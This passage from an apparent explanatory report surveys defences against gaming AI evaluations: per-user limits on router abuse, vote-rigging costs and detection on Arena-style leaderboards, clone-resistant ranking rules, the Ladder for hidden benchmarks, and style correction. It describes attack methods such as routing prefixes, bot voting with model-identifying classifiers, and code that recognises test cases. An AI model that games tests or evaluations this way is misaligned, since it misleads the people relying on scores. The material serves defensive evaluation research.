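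Such a check is fast and takes little compute, but it makes other mistakes. A strict program may reject "one half" when the reference is 0.5. A lax one that only looks for the correct number anywhere in the text would accept a list of every number from 1 to 100. Zhao and colleagues note that developers turned to language models as judges because fixed rules are too inflexible for open-ended answers.

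An operator can check computer code by running it on test cases. A cheat can still write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results, so some tests have to stay secret. Running strangers' code also takes time and an isolated machine. This kind of testing doesn't work for tasks such as writing a wedding speech, where there is no correct answer and nothing to run.

### Limits for each user

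A router's operator can also monitor how often each user's queries reach the stronger, more expensive model. The researchers who attacked RouteLLM's routers suggested raising the threshold for users whose queries reach it unusually often, until their share is normal again. An attacker who put a prefix on every query would then gain little, because the threshold would rise along with the scores. The researchers did not test this.

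If half of all queries normally reach the strong model, the chance of 20 in a row doing so is about one in a million. But a student who asks only maths questions could easily produce the same run, so an unusual share of strong-model queries justifies a review but not a ban. Keeping records for each user would also make a detector such as RerouteGuard more useful, because an attacker who uses a prefix every time should trigger it repeatedly, while most honest users would trigger it only occasionally.

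A fixed allowance is simpler. Suppose the operator loses four cents each time a user gets an expensive answer at the cheap price, and each account may have 100 such answers a month. An attacker can then cost the operator at most $4 a month per account, whatever trick they use. The operator doesn't have to detect anything, but honest people with many hard questions will reach the limit too.

Both methods fail if accounts are free, because an attacker can open a new one whenever the old one runs out or looks suspicious. With 1,000 accounts, the monthly loss in the example would be $4,000. Requiring a payment card or a verified phone number makes each account more expensive, though it turns away some honest users. Charging customers for the model that answers avoids the problem but makes their bills harder to predict.

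## How can leaderboards be made harder to game?

An arena's operators can't tell from a single vote whether it was honest, because people may prefer either answer for reasons of their own. But they can make dishonest votes harder to cast, change how they turn votes into a ranking, or reduce what a developer gains from a small lead.

### The price of a rigged ranking

Huang, Nasr and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, write an attacker's bill as

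cost = (N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the detector

N is the number of prompts or votes the attack needs, and m is the number allowed per account. If the site has no protection, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so the attacker's only significant expense is $440 for the classifier that recognises the target model.

One of the study's simulated attacks took 206,000 prompts to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first. This table shows how much different protections would add to the attack's cost. The $2.20 comes from the study, but the prices of accounts and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated visitors) are invented.

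| Protection | Added cost |
|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA for every prompt, at 0.2 cents each | $412 |
| 100 prompts per account, at $0.50 an account | $1,030 |
| 20 prompts per account, at $5 an account | $51,500 |
| A new prompt every time, at $2.20 each | $453,200 |

Requiring people to log in is a small burden for honest visitors, since most already have an email address or phone number. But they may ask different questions if they are no longer anonymous, which would change what the arena measures. Strict limits on use affect honest visitors more. The researchers suggest basing the limit on how much honest people use the site, for example on their median use, but then about half of them would reach it.

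The last row assumes that the site ignores votes on prompts it has seen before. The attacker then needs a new classifier for each prompt, trained on 50 answers from each of about 30 models, which cost up to $2.20 at the time. This protection costs the attacker by far the most, but only if the attacker needs such a classifier. A developer can instead recognise its own model by a watermark, and Fleisig and colleagues identified open models from prompts other visitors had written. Honest visitors also repeat prompts, so a site might give votes on repeated prompts less weight instead of ignoring them.

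### Looking for suspicious voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues also tried to recognise attackers by their votes. In their method, the site uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest visitor is to make each choice. It multiplies these probabilities across all of a user's votes and compares the product with those of simulated honest users. It flags the account if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a product that low.

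Suppose honest visitors choose a certain model in 40% of its battles. The chance that an honest visitor chooses it ten times out of ten is

0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. An attacker can avoid such an obvious pattern by also voting in other battles. The test caught attackers who voted at random in those other battles, but attackers who followed the public ranking there easily escaped.

The researchers proposed adding random noise to the ratings the site shows, which makes the published ranking slightly false and exposes attackers who copy it. Adding more noise exposed more attackers, but it also put more models in the wrong place for honest readers.

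A 1% threshold would also flag about 4,800 honest users among the 477,000 in the study's voting records. These users cast only 3.5 votes each on average, so the site often has little evidence about any one of them. It therefore makes more sense to discount a flagged user's votes or ask for verification than to ban the user. The researchers concede that it would be almost impossible to stop an attacker who pays many real people to cast a few votes each.

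Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, and stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. The second rule would affect the attack that boosted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the attacker voted in only 1.5% of battles. But attackers who have to vote more often can use the extra votes against rivals of the model they are promoting. Min and colleagues showed that this works well, and after testing several defences they concluded that preventing vote rigging needs continued effort.

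### What Arena does now

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues wrote their study, Arena already had bot detection, limits on each visitor's activity and a check for malicious users. Its operators were adding logins and CAPTCHAs, and they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mentions none of these measures. The entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* from late April to October 2026 mention no new protection against dishonest votes. The old measures may well still be in place, since a site has good reason not to describe its fraud checks in detail.

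The published rules mostly concern developers:

- Arena lists only "first-party foundation models" that are available to the public worldwide. The version from April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), did not include the words "first-party". The new wording should keep out copies of somebody else's model, but not several similar models from one developer.
- A developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, so it can't withdraw a model that is doing badly. It can still withdraw an unreleased one.
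- A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Such a rule would have covered a case like Llama 4 Maverick.
- If a model collected votes before its release, its score stays "preliminary" until it has enough new ones. This now applies however many versions the developer tested, whereas the rule announced in 2025 applied only above ten.

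The last rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether the old votes still count once the label is gone. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason, but the change shows that dropping older votes is practical.

Arena has also changed how often it shows each model. Under its September 2025 policy, it showed a model more often if the model's score was high or still uncertain, which helped anyone trying to promote a strong new model. The current policy typically gives all public models the same chance of being shown, although Arena can adjust this.

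### Giving weak models' wins less weight

Checks on voters don't help against someone who enters copies of another model, because every vote can be honest. The copies lower the rating of the target's rival by beating it in battles.

Fleisig and colleagues propose counting the wins of weak models for less. Their method first orders the models by how many others each one beats head to head. It then multiplies the wins of the model in place r by

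weight = (1 - β) + β/r

and fits the Bradley-Terry model as usual. If β is 0, nothing changes. If β is 0.75, wins by the first-placed model count in full, those by the tenth count for 0.325 and those by the fiftieth for 0.265.

The idea comes from Nauru's elections, where a first choice is worth 1 point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point, and so on. Studies found that voting strategically and running extra candidates seem to work far less well there than under Kiribati's ordinary Borda count.

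The researchers tested five values of β on 55 models, each time adding ten copies of whichever model helped the target most. The last column is calculated from the correlation they report between the old and new rankings.

| β | Largest gain | Mean gain | Pairs of models that change order without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual method) | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0% |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.4% |
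| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 7.4% |

The preferred setting was 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the mean gain. This setting therefore prevents the extreme cases without making an ordinary attack less worthwhile. Only 0.5 lowered both the largest gain and the mean. At full strength, the method made the average attack much more effective, perhaps because moving from second place to first doubles the weight of a model's wins.

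The researchers chose the best setting using the same data they tested it on, so another arena might need a different setting. They also didn't test the method against dishonest votes or carefully chosen prompts.

### Balancing the prompts

An arena can give each group of prompts a fixed weight to protect against people who flood it with questions that suit their favourite model. Suppose a model wins 50% of 900 English battles and 80% of 100 Hungarian ones, or 53% overall. If its supporters add 500 Hungarian battles and it wins 80% of those too, its overall win rate rises to 62%. With weights fixed at 90% for English and 10% for Hungarian, its win rate would have stayed at 53%.

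Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving every group the same weight, but report no test of this. Equal weights would also stop the flood from having any effect, but the model in the example would have 65% from the start, because Hungarian would count as much as English. Small groups would also become a target, because if a language has only 20 battles and the same weight as English, a few rigged votes in it can have more effect than thousands in English. Weights based on how people actually use the models would be safer, though somebody has to decide what counts as actual use.

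Fixed groups also miss patterns the operator didn't think of. Fleisig and colleagues therefore outline a version of the Bradley-Terry model that measures how similar each prompt and answer is to all the others. A new comparison adds less when there are already many like it. They present this as a theoretical proposal and note that it could require a lot of computation.

Since September 2025, LMArena has already been filtering out requests for pictures that people sent to its text arena by mistake. Those prompts clearly didn't belong there, but a question in Hungarian is legitimate, and only the number of such questions is suspicious.

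### Correcting for style

Arena's style control deals with honest voters who favour long or heavily formatted answers. It works by adding extra features to Arena's Bradley-Terry model. In a simple version that corrects only for length,

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A - θ_B + γ × (length of A's answer - length of B's answer)

The site uses all its votes to estimate γ and the models' strengths together. If longer answers win more often than the strengths alone would predict, γ is positive. Each kind of formatting, such as lists or headings, can have its own term.

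Suppose γ is 0.1 per hundred words, and A beats B 55% of the time with answers that are 200 words longer. The log-odds of A winning are ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2, and length accounts for 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the two models' corrected strengths are equal.

Using regression to correct scores for answer length is fair if the extra words were padding, but not if they made the answers better. The regression can't separate these cases because its data show only that longer answers won. It also corrects only for what the site measures, so a developer can still gain from flattery or false confidence. And because the correction is an average, it can be wrong for a particular question. A long answer may be welcome when someone asks about a contract but annoying when they ask for the time of a train.

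Arena uses the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. In these battles, people tended to prefer the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias before it began counting these votes in May.

In July Arena also launched a leaderboard based on factual accuracy as well as votes. Its ranking of AI agents, introduced in June, relies on how the agents and their users behave during real work. Such signals can be harder to fake than a vote, but they also need careful design. One score measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, so Arena changed the score in September to give credit for getting things right the first time.

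Another of these scores now uses a language model to decide whether an agent's command failed, which reintroduces the weaknesses of AI judges. Arena reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

A developer can gain by entering the same model twice and advertising whichever copy happens to score higher. Hays and colleagues propose a rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, that makes every developer choose in advance by ranking its own models. After the vote, each model receives the lowest of its own score and the scores of the models its developer ranked above it.

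Suppose a developer enters model X and a clone, X', and ranks X first. There are two equally likely outcomes:

| Scores from the votes | Final scores | Developer's best score |
|---|---|---|
| X 1030, X' 1010 | X 1030, X' 1010 | 1030 |
| X 1010, X' 1030 | X 1010, X' 1010 | 1010 |

The developer's best score is always X's score, as it would be without the clone. It averages 1020, whereas under the usual rule the developer would get 1030 every time.

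Taking the lowest score matters because averaging would still reward the developer for submitting a clone. A related method for academic conferences, in which authors rank their own papers, averages scores that contradict the author's ranking. If the leaderboard did this, both copies would get 1020 in the second case, and the developer's best score would average 1025.

Clones still have a small effect under You-Rank-We-Rank because they change which opponents everyone meets. Hays and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the most a developer can gain by doing anything other than entering each model once falls at least as fast as 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. They measure this gain in first places, weighted by how much the developer values each leaderboard. The full theorem also requires many models, because part of the bound on the gain shrinks only as more models enter.

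The proof assumes that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that every pair gets the same number of votes, and that the models' strengths aren't too far apart. It doesn't assume that developers rank their models honestly. In simulations based on Arena's ratings, adding up to five clones brought almost no benefit on average, though a few models still rose by up to about two places.

Honest rankings from developers also make the results more accurate. If a developer ranks its own models correctly, the largest error in any model's score can't increase. In the simulations, the final ranking was usually more accurate even when developers made mistakes, unless the mistakes were very large.

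But developers may have a reason to lie about which of their models is better. Suppose a company has a strong private model and a slightly weaker open one, and cares most about winning the leaderboard for open models. If it honestly ranks the private model first, an unlucky score for that model will drag the open one down too, so the company is better off putting the open model first. Hays and colleagues show that applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but then two models can appear in a different order on different leaderboards. Another version ignores the developer's ranking when the votes clearly separate two models.

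A more serious problem is that models enter a real arena one at a time. A developer could enter a clone, look at its score, and then enter another clone and rank it above the last, repeating this until one scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem for future work. Under its policy, Arena doesn't ask developers to rank their models.

### Protecting fixed benchmarks

On a benchmark with fixed questions, the simplest protection is to keep the questions secret and tell developers only their scores. This works best if the leaderboard operator runs the model on its own computers, because if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question during the test.

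Even when a test is hidden, people can use the scores of earlier submissions to get a higher one. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set gets about 50%, give or take half a percentage point. The person then flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and submits the majority answer to each question. This final submission would get about 60% right, without any knowledge of the subject or the questions.

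*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, proposes that the operator publish a new score, rounded, only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise, the competitor sees the old score again. With a margin of two points, the first random set in the example would get 50%, and a later one would need more than 52%, which is four standard errors above chance. The person would almost certainly see 50% a thousand times and learn nothing from the scores.

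With n questions and k submissions, the error in the published best score is at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's error depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm, so even a very large number of submissions adds little error. But the Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than its margin, and leading models' scores often differ by less than that. It also can't stop a developer from training on questions similar to those in the test.

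Tune-before-test addresses that problem by having the operator train every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. In the earlier example of a race between two developers, each unit of money spent on training added a full point, so B could overtake A's half-point lead by spending one unit. If the operator's training has already given both models most of the improvement that such training can produce, another unit might add only 0.1 points. B would then have to spend more than five units to win a prize worth 3.5, so the race would never start.

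Training each model on the task before testing it requires access to the model's weights or a service that lets outsiders train it, and some developers offer neither. The resulting score also measures how well a model can learn the task, but most customers will use the model as it comes.

An operator can also limit how many private versions a developer may test. This would reduce the gain from picking the luckiest version, but basing the public rating only on new votes eliminates that gain. A limit is still useful because each private test gives the developer more of the arena's conversations to train on.

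### How much to publish

Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data so anyone can check the leaderboard. In April 2026 it also released the complete history of its leaderboards. The published votes let outsiders discover how few votes separated the leading models, and how much adding models and choosing prompts could change the order.

The same records also help attackers. In Min and colleagues' simulations, attackers gained more places when they had the full record of votes than when they saw only the public ratings. Publishing votes also conflicts with the plan to catch attackers with a slightly false ranking, because an attacker with enough published votes can run the site's code and work out the true order.

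The most useful things for a leaderboard to keep private are its exact rules for flagging accounts and its most recent votes. It could publish votes after a delay of several months, which would still allow audits but give attackers only outdated data. Outsiders also need account records to count rigged votes, and since publishing those would expose users, the site could share them with an independent auditor instead. Keeping the ranking method secret would achieve little, since the Bradley-Terry formula has been public since 1952. Hiding the models' answers wouldn't help much either, because an attacker can ask any public model for new ones.

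Secrecy is easier to justify for a fixed benchmark, because published questions are easy to train on. But if the questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether the benchmark's answers are right. An operator can publish old questions when it replaces them, so that others can at least check the quality of past tests.

### Ties and groups instead of exact ranks

Much of the incentive to gain a few points comes from ranking models in a numbered list. Hays and colleagues point out that an arena could put its models in groups instead.

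With fixed groups, a small gain changes a model's placement only if the model is near a boundary. If ratings are spread evenly, an extra 11 points would move 22% of models into a higher group when each group covers 50 points, and 55% when each covers 20. Wider groups remove more of the incentive to cheat but give readers less information, since a 50-point group could contain nearly all of Arena's top twenty. A developer whose model is just below a boundary would also have more reason to cheat than before, because a point or two would now place it level with a whole group of better models.

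A site could avoid fixed boundaries by listing every model whose confidence interval overlaps the leader's as joint first. This would make it harder to take first place alone, since a clear lead took far more changed votes than a simple swap in Oyarhoseini and colleagues' tests. But it would favor models with fewer votes, because their intervals are wider. If the leader had 10,000 votes, a rival 25 points behind would share first place with only 1,000 votes but be clearly second with 10,000. A site that uses ties should therefore require a minimum precision before it lets a model share a place.

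Groups and ties would not work well if the site kept publishing exact scores, because journalists and advertisers could easily put the models back in order. Hiding the scores would prevent this but make the ranking harder to audit. Both methods would also do little against a specially tuned model like Meta's, which ranked 30 places above the public version.
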